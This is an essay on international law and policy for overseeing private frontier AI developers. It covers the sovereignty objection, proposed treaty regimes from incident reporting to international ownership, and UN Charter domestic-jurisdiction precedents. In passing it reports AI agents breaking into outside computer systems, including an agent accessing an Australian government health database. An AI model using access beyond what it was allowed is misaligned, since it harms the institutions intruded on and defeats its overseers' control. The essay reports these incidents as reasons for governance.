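# International oversight of private frontier AI and the limits of state sovereignty

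## Frontier AI companies and the objection from sovereignty

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training and testing them. Private companies in a few countries do most of this work. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and smaller developers such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. A developer is any company or public body that trains a frontier model, and its home state is any state whose law governs it because it is incorporated or operates there. A developer can have more than one home state. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

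Frontier AI can cause harm across borders, and a growing number of governments want some form of international oversight. Oversight here means any standing power to obtain information about AI development, judge it against a standard, or permit, restrict or stop it. The sovereignty objection is the legal argument that AI development is a domestic matter, so international oversight of it would be unlawful intervention.

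### Why states without developers want a say

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, gave the basic reason in November 2026. A couple of places develop the models, he said, but "the risk can travel anywhere". In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he said that many countries lack the computing power and talent to develop AI, as well as the capacity to test models from elsewhere or prepare for a cybersecurity breach. He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The gap is very wide, though the figures are a rough measure because they count general incident response teams, not people who can evaluate AI models.

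Wealthy states are exposed too. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Some failures are also hard to see from a company's home state. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A regulator who tests mainly in English or Chinese could easily miss this.

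Another complaint, made by Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, is that small states often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. An interviewer asked Mottley whether a frontier AI company should have to pay when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and whether her government needs a "kill switch" to end the country's use of that company's models in an emergency. She answered yes and said that the power to end the service had to be a condition of the sale, allAfrica reported.

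### Treaty, custom and international organisations

Sovereignty is a state's legal authority over its territory and people, without subordination to any other state. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organization on the sovereign equality of its members, so Barbados and the United States are equal in law despite their difference in power. There is therefore no world legislature that could pass a frontier AI act for everyone. Obligations have to come from the states themselves, mainly through treaty or custom.

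The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty, in substance, as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the states call it (Article 2(1)(a)). The name therefore does not settle whether the "calls" and "frameworks" that governments issue on AI are treaties. A framework may be a treaty, as the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is, or it may bind nobody, depending on whether the states meant to take on legal obligations. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party state without that state's consent.

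Article 38(1)(b) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". A customary rule exists when states follow a consistent practice and believe that the law requires it. It can bind a state that never signed a treaty, although a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming may be exempt. Frontier AI is too recent for states to have developed much practice specific to it, so the customary rules that bear on it are older and more general.

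An international organisation is a body that states set up, usually by treaty, with a legal personality separate from theirs. Examples include the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In a 1996 advisory opinion requested by the World Health Organization about nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice explained that such organisations lack the general competence of states and have the powers their founders give them.

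International law does not normally bind companies. A company cannot join a treaty on AI oversight, and its conduct does not count as the state practice that forms customary international law. There are limited exceptions. Many investment treaties let a foreign company bring claims against a state, and individuals, including executives, can be held responsible for international crimes. But treaties normally reach companies through domestic law. Suppose a group of states concludes a treaty that obliges each party to ensure that every frontier model passes an independent test before release. Each party then passes a statute requiring the test and gives a regulator the power to enforce it against developers. If a developer's home state never joins, the treaty does not oblige that state to pass the statute, and the developer has no obligations under the treaty for what it does at home, however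 many other states have joined.

### Government positions in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It followed incidents earlier in the year in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. The signatories declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and they made three requests:

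1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
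3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The wording is cautious, since the signatories asked states to explore creating an institution but did not commit to founding one. The request to companies leaves open who would make the testing mandatory. Ordinarily, only a government with authority over the company can do that.

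Leaders or ministers of 20 states signed at the launch, along with the President of the European Commission. The states included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, probably because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The total had reached 30 states by 22 October, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026), and 32 by 20 November, according to Global Issues. The signatories come from several regions but do not include the states that matter most for enforcement. The United States and China were both absent in late October, as The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* pointed out.

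The signatories' first follow-up was modest. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reported that leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting on 28 October, after which experts from interested states were to discuss possible international mechanisms. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, proposed a pilot programme for sharing reports of serious failures and near misses, modelled on civil aviation. Hakan Fidan, the Turkish foreign minister, suggested voluntary guidelines and mutual recognition of safety evaluations and, according to Sabah, also proposed opening the existing international network of AI safety institutes to every willing country. Any state could join these schemes without accepting an outside authority over its developers.

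The United States set out the opposite view on 23 September at a meeting of the UN Security Council, which can make decisions binding on all UN members. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence" ("superintelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported him as saying that a prosperous future would come from "sovereign nations" that adopt the technology and responsible companies that build it, not from a global regulator. He added, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf."

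Kratsios supported international dialogue provided that it did not drift towards global governance, and he did not reject all regulation. He listed what the United States was already doing, such as working with developers to test new capabilities and coordinating the repair of software vulnerabilities. Given these measures, he saw no reason to constrain development with "new global governance structures", as the Turkish broadcaster A News quoted him. He advised other governments to legislate for their own people in the same way. Under this approach, Barbados could regulate the use of American models in Barbados but would have no say over how an American company trains them. In the passages that MeriTalk and A News quoted, Kratsios stated policy and did not invoke a particular rule of international law.

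China argued for shared governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council against "digital hegemony" by powers that dominate AI and described the technology as "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also called for technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. It had already supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. But the same document urged respect for national sovereignty and opposed the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, so China's support for UN governance does not imply a general willingness to admit foreign inspectors. It is unclear how China would respond to a concrete proposal for oversight of its own developers. The two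 powers reached a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents around the same time, which the Center on International Cooperation listed alongside the coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes.

Two months later, the UN and Barbados co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses off the agenda. At the close, Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI risk management framework. Its proposed elements include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can implement the others. He wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*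 (2026).

Three days before, Gill had said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own national systems for AI safety. Guterres also told the summit that he did not assume a one-size-fits-all model, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026). A framework of this kind requires little of a reluctant state. Independent oversight is harder, because without a treaty or a national statute an evaluator would depend on the developer's cooperation. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

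### The objection in three premises

The American statement comes close to the sovereignty objection but does not lay it out as a legal argument. Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The development of AI on a state's territory is that state's own affair.
2. International law forbids outsiders to intervene in such affairs.
3. International oversight of AI development is intervention.

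If these premises are true, international oversight is unlawful, at least where the home state has not agreed to it. The argument is formally valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that a word such as "affair" or "intervention" changes meaning within the argument.

The claim about territory relies on domestic jurisdiction, which covers the matters that international law leaves to each state to decide alone. The claim is supported by the fact that the offices, the engineers and often the data centres are inside the home state, whose legislature already has authority over them. The effects abroad, of which the Australian database is a small example, count against it. The main question is whether the place of an activity determines whose affair it is. Harm to other countries might take the activity out of domestic jurisdiction, and so might the human-rights exception, the accepted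 view that serious human-rights questions are not a state's domestic affair alone.

The claim about intervention relies on the rule of non-intervention, which forbids states from coercing one another in matters each may decide freely. Lawyers dispute the rule's scope more than its existence. Coercion is pressure that deprives a state of free choice, but lawyers disagree about how much pressure that takes. Public criticism, trade restrictions and threats of force all put pressure on a government, but to different degrees. Whether the rule limits international organisations in the same way as states is a separate question.

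The premise that oversight is intervention has to hold for a wide range of powers. An international body might collect incident reports, as in Wong's pilot, or publish comparable evaluations of models. It might verify compliance with a standard, or help states do so, as the institution in the Finnish-Norwegian Call would. It might also order a developer to stop a training run, though neither the Call nor the list of elements from Bridgetown expressly proposes this. Anyone who objects to all oversight on grounds of sovereignty must hold that even collecting reports is intervention. A narrower objection would apply only to the power to restrict or stop development.

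States without frontier AI developers also appeal to sovereignty, but in support of international rules. Mottley argued in Bridgetown that countries should develop AI locally to safeguard their national sovereignty, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council that any technology affecting war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was the Council's business. These governments see foreign AI systems as the threat to a state's authority over its own territory, and international rules as a way to protect that authority.

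### Private developers and a law made for states

International oversight would face a separate difficulty even if the objection from sovereignty were wrong. International bodies deal with states, but private companies hold most of the model weights (the numerical parameters produced by training), computing clusters and test results. A treaty ratified by the United States would give an international inspector a claim against the United States, but would not by itself give the inspector access to Anthropic's offices. That access would need a basis in American law, and American officials willing to apply that law against a company that may have trade secrets to protect.

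Guterres said in Bridgetown that power once shifted among countries but is now moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". He conceded that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are not adequately equipped for this. Governments have responded in part by involving the companies in diplomacy. France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to a working lunch at the G7 summit in June 2026, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* called unprecedented. Developers also signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security alongside governments, though BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

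A company invited to speak at the Security Council does not gain the legal standing of a state. At the Council's meeting on 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged international cooperation to manage the risks of AI, while their home state, the United States, rejected new structures for such cooperation. The two companies could offer to admit evaluators, but because sovereignty belongs to the state, they could not consent to a treaty on behalf of the United States.

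## Forms of international oversight

International oversight can take very different institutional forms. The table orders them by how far they reach into a state.

| Form | Whom the body oversees | What it may demand | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Nobody directly | Nothing; it uses published and volunteered evidence | A gap in the report |
| Incident reporting | States, which collect reports from companies | Prompt notice of serious failures | Complaints, or arbitration if a treaty provides for it |
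| Peer review | States and their regulators | Laws, data and answers to questions | A critical public report |
| Certification | States | Proof that national law meets a standard and that regulators enforce it | Loss of access to markets or technology |
| Inspection | Company sites, with the state's permission | Entry, records and equipment counts | A finding of non-compliance, then sanctions |
| Licensing | Companies, usually through the state | An application before training, and obedience to a pause order | A ban that the state must enforce |
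| International ownership | Everyone outside the body | The facilities themselves | Treatment of any rival facility as a violation |

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, illustrates the differences. It plans to train a model on 50,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, each capable of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Large training runs use only part of that capacity. At 40%, the cluster would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and a run of just under four months would total 2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the figure Belfield (2024) gives for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The example assumes that Larkfield's home state has joined each arrangement in turn.

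### Scientific assessment

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members first met in March 2026. Secretary-General Guterres told them their mandate was "intentionally broad", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Their preliminary report of 1 July covered seven domains, including security, human rights and the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

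The panel has no power over states or companies. Under the resolution that created it, its job is to produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" synthesis of existing research. The panel could ask Larkfield for its safety tests, but if the company declined, it would have to work from published material. Strictly speaking, this falls short of oversight because the panel cannot compel disclosure. The panel still matters because later standards would probably rest on its findings. Its preliminary report called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

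Even this mild arrangement has drawn political criticism. McNeil (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" cannot settle what counts as a risk or how states should attract investment in AI. He has a point about investment, but his objection is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether a given model can find software vulnerabilities. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, made a more general point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He wrote that such scientific bodies need freedom from political influence but lose authority if governments do not accept them as legitimate.

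At the Global Dialogue, governments discuss what to do with the panel's findings. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The first co-chairs reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The new co-chairs must hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on priority areas in time for a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Dialogue cannot instruct Larkfield or its home state, and at most states could use it to agree on building something stronger.

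### Incident reporting

Wong's proposed pilot for sharing reports of AI failures would be voluntary, but states already have a binding model for nuclear accidents. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Article 2 requires a state to notify "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the states that an accident may physically affect. Under Article 11, a dispute can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, although a state may opt out of these procedures when it joins.

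A similar AI treaty would also place the reporting duty on the state. Suppose one of Larkfield's agents breaks into a hospital network in a neighbouring country during testing. The home state can report the break-in only if it knows about it, so it probably needs a law requiring Larkfield to tell the regulator. Nuclear accidents are also easier to detect from outside. Swedish monitoring stations picked up radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident, but the hospital might never learn whose agent broke into its network.

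### Peer review among regulators

In bank regulation, regulators also examine one another's rules. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force, and members put the standards into their own law. Teams from other members then compare the national rules with the standards and publish a grade. In 2014 the committee graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because of an exemption for certain derivatives trades. The Union kept the exemption and faced no formal penalty.

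The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009, works in much the same way across the wider financial system. Its members commit to periodic peer reviews under a charter that creates no legal rights or obligations.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives the harmonisation of capital requirements as an example of a "transgovernmental" approach, in which mid-level officials write the standards and national governments enforce them. It combines expert rules with national sovereignty. In an AI version, reviewers would visit Larkfield's regulator to ask whether it had tested the new model and how it had handled the results, but they would have no right to enter Larkfield's offices.

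Competition between states weakens this approach. A government that expects economic or military gains from a faster AI industry may not change its mind because of a critical report. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore think national standards are more promising for governing AI use than AI development. They also warn that harmonisation usually begins among a few leading states and may exclude countries without an AI industry from crucial decisions.

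### Certification of states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a regime with a heavier penalty. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states that had adopted them in law and could enforce them. It would certify jurisdictions and leave the companies to national regulators. Participating states would then refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. (Whether international law allows such import bans is a separate question.)

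The design borrows from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national systems of aviation safety but does not ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against the international standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from the United States. Each state decides only who may enter its own market, and a country whose airlines want to fly there has a strong reason to comply.

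For AI, Trager and colleagues sketched three national licences. The home state would license:

- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations
- companies that train on more than a set amount of computing power
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 chips

Larkfield would need the first two, and the operator of its data centre would need the third. Before training began, Larkfield would have to describe its training procedure, data and hardware, and the regulator would check that it used the hardware it had named. The international organisation would examine how well the regulator did this. If the home state lost its certificate, Larkfield could lose its foreign customers even if it had done nothing wrong.

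Trager and colleagues also suggested making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Each member would then already have the ban in law, so it would take political effort to avoid punishing a violator rather than to punish one. They conceded that if one key state left, others could follow one after another.

They wrote that giving states some flexibility in applying the standards would preserve national sovereignty. Having companies deal only with national regulators would also ease the fear of industrial espionage, since other states might try to use an international inspectorate to learn a developer's secrets. Smaller states without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

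The aviation comparison is weakest for the United States, the country that matters most. The American aviation authority can exclude a small country's airlines with little harm to the United States. But other countries could punish an uncertified United States only by giving up products that contain American AI, and many of them have no good substitute. The sanction therefore works better on states that depend on foreign markets than on the main supplier.

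### Inspection and the supply of chips

Belfield's proposal depends on overseeing data centres and controlling access to advanced chips. National regulators would first require companies to assess the risks of a frontier training run before it starts, protect the model from theft, report on the use of large data centres and submit to safety tests before release. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems, and later try out audits and inspections of data centres. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would allow only states with a certified regulatory system to import the most advanced chips.

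Belfield chose chips because so few companies make them. He reported that the nuclear-related goods governments control through the Nuclear Suppliers Group have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Frontier training also needs large, visible buildings and a great deal of electricity. He acknowledged that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers could make progress without ever larger concentrations of chips.

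Under the full version, inspectors would visit Larkfield's data centre to count the chips, look for tampering and compare what they found with the usage reports. If the home state turned them away, it would stop receiving new chips, but the 50,000 already installed would keep working. Larkfield could finish its four-month run before the shortage had much effect, so the sanction would threaten its next model more than the current one.

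It also gives the most leverage to the states that control the supply, chiefly the United States and its allies. A country that learned to make its own advanced chips could ignore it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues name China as a possible example. The national layer has weakened too. In 2024, Belfield could build on a US executive order requiring developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

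### Licensing and the power to stop a run

Under certification and inspection, decisions about a particular model stay with national authorities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would move some of those decisions to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Any training run above a set amount of computation would require audits of the model and of the company's information security and governance. The network would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Larkfield might then have to stop halfway through its run even if its own government wanted it to continue.

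Such a power needs a trigger that others can check. Computation is the usual first filter because it is measurable and tends to rise with capability. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Larkfield would exceed all of them, as well as the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

It is much harder to decide whether a model above the threshold is too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues noted that Britain's AI Security Institute has said current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cited the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model may answer hard biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. The institutes may therefore never be able to pause Larkfield if they must prove danger, and Larkfield may never get permission to continue if it must prove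 safety. Other proposals in the review put the burden of proof on the developer.

The most restrictive licensing plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. They acknowledged that the political will does not yet exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts a similar plan into treaty language. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

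Article IV of the draft divides training runs by size:

| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report to the international agency before starting; the agency can refuse, monitor or pause the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban, unless two thirds of the agency's Executive Council agree to an exception |

The ban on further training of an existing model begins at 10²³ FLOP. The reports must include all the training code, and agency staff must have supervised access to the data. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend that period any number of times.

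Article V would require states to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. It would take about five years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations. Larkfield's cluster would pass that limit in 14 hours.

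The chip limit matches the lower training thresholds less closely. Sixteen chips, which nobody would be monitoring, reach 10²² operations in about 18 days, by which point the run should have been reported, and reach the 10²³ limit for further training in six months. Better methods would also weaken the main limit. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, then in five years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 3 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. To address this, the draft lets the agency lower its thresholds and restricts research into more efficient training (Article VIII). The agency's authority would therefore extend beyond data centres to what scientists may study and publish.

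Larkfield could not lawfully carry out its planned training run, and its home state would have to stop it. If the state refused, the Executive Council could call for sanctions or require the state to give up hardware. As a last resort, Article XII also permits individual parties to sabotage AI development or destroy AI hardware by military action, including in countries that never joined the treaty. A treaty cannot by itself take away a non-party's rights, so the drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article allows self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one.

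### International ownership and the Baruch Plan

The idea of handing a dangerous technology to an international owner dates from March 1946, when a group of American officials and advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal reported on how to control atomic energy. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the group unanimously rejected a system that left dangerous work to nations and relied on inspectors to police it, because inspectors would have to work out whether each activity was peaceful, and national rivalry would turn every doubtful case into a dispute. The group wanted an international authority to control the whole process, including the uranium and thorium mines. Any mine or plant run by a nation would then be a warning sign, whatever its stated purpose.

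Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would be punished, and permanent members of the Security Council could not veto their own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

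The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and it would not give up the veto. Its delegates also objected that the authority's powers would violate state sovereignty. The commission endorsed the main points of the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council.

Some recent AI proposals revive parts of it. The review by Scholefield and colleagues describes several in which only a joint international laboratory could train models above a certain size. Belfield considered a narrower version, in which a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would eventually absorb the separate frontier projects. Such a partnership would be easier to set up than a world authority, but it would exclude China.

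### The trade-off between monitoring and sovereignty

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the reasoning of 1946 to AI. A limit on training leaves the chips with companies and states, so inspectors must examine their data centres closely enough to tell permitted jobs from forbidden ones. Under an international monopoly, nobody else may hold enough computing power for a dangerous run, so monitors mainly need to know where the chips are, and they can track them from the few factories that make them. States would admit fewer inspectors under a monopoly but lose more authority, and Larkfield's home state, for example, could no longer decide whether to have a frontier AI industry.

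A monopoly needs less monitoring only as long as dangerous models require large clusters. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if modest AI systems could help someone build a biological weapon, a monopoly would need global verification as well. It would then have the drawbacks of both arrangements. Cheaper training would have the same effect.

Another objection is that a state or group of states might capture the monopoly and exclude everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries of the Global South to hesitate before trusting richer ones with it. They discuss technical safeguards, such as training runs that cannot start until several governments have entered their keys. They also suggest building the facilities where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. This might reassure the major powers, but it would do little for countries such as Barbados that could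 not carry out such an attack.

History gives limited support to either option. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The United States and the Soviet Union did admit each other's inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, but they had other nuclear weapons to rely on. The lack of precedent is at least as strong an argument against a monopoly, since the one serious attempt to establish one failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible.

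They do see one advantage in companies leading the research today, since a government may accept outside monitoring of a company more readily than monitoring of its own military laboratories. For a monopoly, however, private ownership adds an obstacle that Baruch did not face, because the American government already controlled the country's atomic programme. An AI authority would have to acquire Larkfield's chips and model weights from a company with shareholders and creditors. If Larkfield were American and refused to sell, the government would need legal authority to take them and would have to pay just compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

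## Domestic jurisdiction

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter is the usual legal basis for the claim that a state's AI industry is its own affair. Under it, nothing in the Charter authorises the UN to "intervene in matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", or requires members to submit such matters to settlement under the Charter. The exception is enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council act against threats to the peace. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen, in *Limitations on the Functions of the United Nations*, listed Article 2(7) among the important restrictions on the organisation.

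### Whom Article 2(7) binds

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter restrains the UN and does not mention action by states. *The principle of non-intervention in international law*, Mingashang's 2025 proposal to the UN's International Law Commission, quotes the French judge Gilbert Guillaume, who concluded from the drafting records that the provision was meant to regulate the UN itself and not its members. Mingashang argues that a ban on the UN must apply all the more to a single state. The article's wording gives this argument little support, but states do face a separate customary rule of non-intervention.

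Article 2(7) limits only what "the present Charter" authorises, so states can still grant powers by another treaty. If Larkfield's home state joined a separate AI organisation and agreed to inspections, the inspectors' authority would come from that organisation's treaty, and Article 2(7) would not apply.

The founders could still write in their own restriction. UNESCO's constitution has a clause in almost the same words as Article 2(7), and Mingashang points to similar provisions in the founding agreements of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency gives states weaker protection. Article III(D) requires the agency to observe states' sovereign rights, but subject to the statute and the agency's agreements with those states. An inspector who enters a plant under such an agreement therefore does not breach the clause.

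Article 2(7) of the UN Charter applies to bodies that the UN sets up under the Charter, such as the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue.

### From "solely" to "essentially"

The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, contained an earlier version of the rule in Article 15(8).

| | League Covenant, Article 15(8) | UN Charter, Article 2(7) |
|---|---|---|
| Body restrained | The League Council, when a dispute came before it | The UN as a whole |
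| Domestic matters | Those "solely" within domestic jurisdiction "by international law" | Those "essentially" within domestic jurisdiction |
| What the body may not do | Recommend a settlement | Intervene, or require members to submit the matter to settlement |
| Who decides what is domestic | The League Council | Not specified |
| Exception | None | Enforcement measures under Chapter VII |

The Charter's change from "solely" to "essentially" made it easier to claim a matter as domestic, because a subject with one international element may still be "essentially" domestic. The drafters wanted the broader protection partly because the UN would deal with economic and social questions that the League had mostly left alone. They also dropped the reference to international law. John Foster Dulles, an adviser to the American delegation, defended this by arguing that international law kept changing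 and was hard to define. The Charter therefore contains no test for what is domestic, and lawyers still rely on the one that judges worked out under the Covenant.

### The Nationality Decrees opinion

In November 1921 France gave French nationality to people born in Tunis or the French zone of Morocco who had a foreign parent also born there. Some, including families from Malta, were British subjects. Britain protested and asked for arbitration. Raymond Poincaré, the French prime minister, refused because he considered nationality too closely bound up with the constitution of a state. When Britain took the dispute to the League Council, France invoked Article 15(8). The two governments then agreed to have the Council ask the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, whether the matter was solely domestic.

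The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923) described domestic matters as those that international law does not in principle regulate, "though they may very closely concern the interests of more than one State". Whether a matter is domestic is "an essentially relative question" that depends on the development of international relations. Nationality was still a domestic matter in 1923. But if a state has accepted obligations that restrict its freedom over a domestic matter, it loses the protection of Article 15(8) against the states entitled to invoke those obligations, while keeping it against other states.

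The Court also held that Britain, as the complaining state, had to do more than mention a treaty to defeat France's claim of domestic jurisdiction. Its legal grounds had to justify a "provisional conclusion" that they mattered to the dispute. If they did, and France's right to issue the decrees depended on what those grounds meant or whether they were still valid, the dispute was a matter of international law even if France later won it.

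Britain met this test. France had legislated for protectorates, so its powers there depended on its treaties with Tunis and Morocco and on the terms on which other countries had recognised the protectorates. Britain also relied on its own treaties with Morocco (1856) and Tunis (1875), which partly exempted British subjects from local authority. According to the University of Melbourne's case note *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, France replied that a change of circumstances had ended these treaties. That reply was itself an argument about international law. The Court advised that the matter was not solely domestic and left open whether the decrees were valid. France and Britain settled the Tunis dispute later that year without giving up their legal positions.

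Nationality has since become less of a domestic matter, as states have concluded treaties on statelessness and discrimination. The same could happen to AI, but not through diplomatic attention alone. The Finnish-Norwegian Call and the Bridgetown summit imposed no legal obligation on any home state, so under the 1923 test they did not remove AI development from domestic jurisdiction.

### The Peace Treaties opinion

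The International Court of Justice considered the Charter's wording on domestic jurisdiction in a dispute over the peace treaties that followed the Second World War. In those treaties, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had agreed to secure human rights and to let commissions settle treaty disputes. When Allied governments accused them of violations, all three denied the charge and refused to appoint their members to the commissions. In October 1949 the General Assembly asked the Court whether they had to. The three governments objected that the Assembly was intervening in their domestic affairs.

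In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania* (1950), the International Court of Justice rejected the domestic-jurisdiction objection. It held that interpreting a treaty to determine whether its dispute procedure applies cannot be an essentially domestic question. The Charter's drafters had replaced "solely" with "essentially", but the change made no difference in that context. The ruling is narrow because the Court did not examine the alleged violations or decide whether a government's treatment of its own people is an international matter when no treaty covers it.

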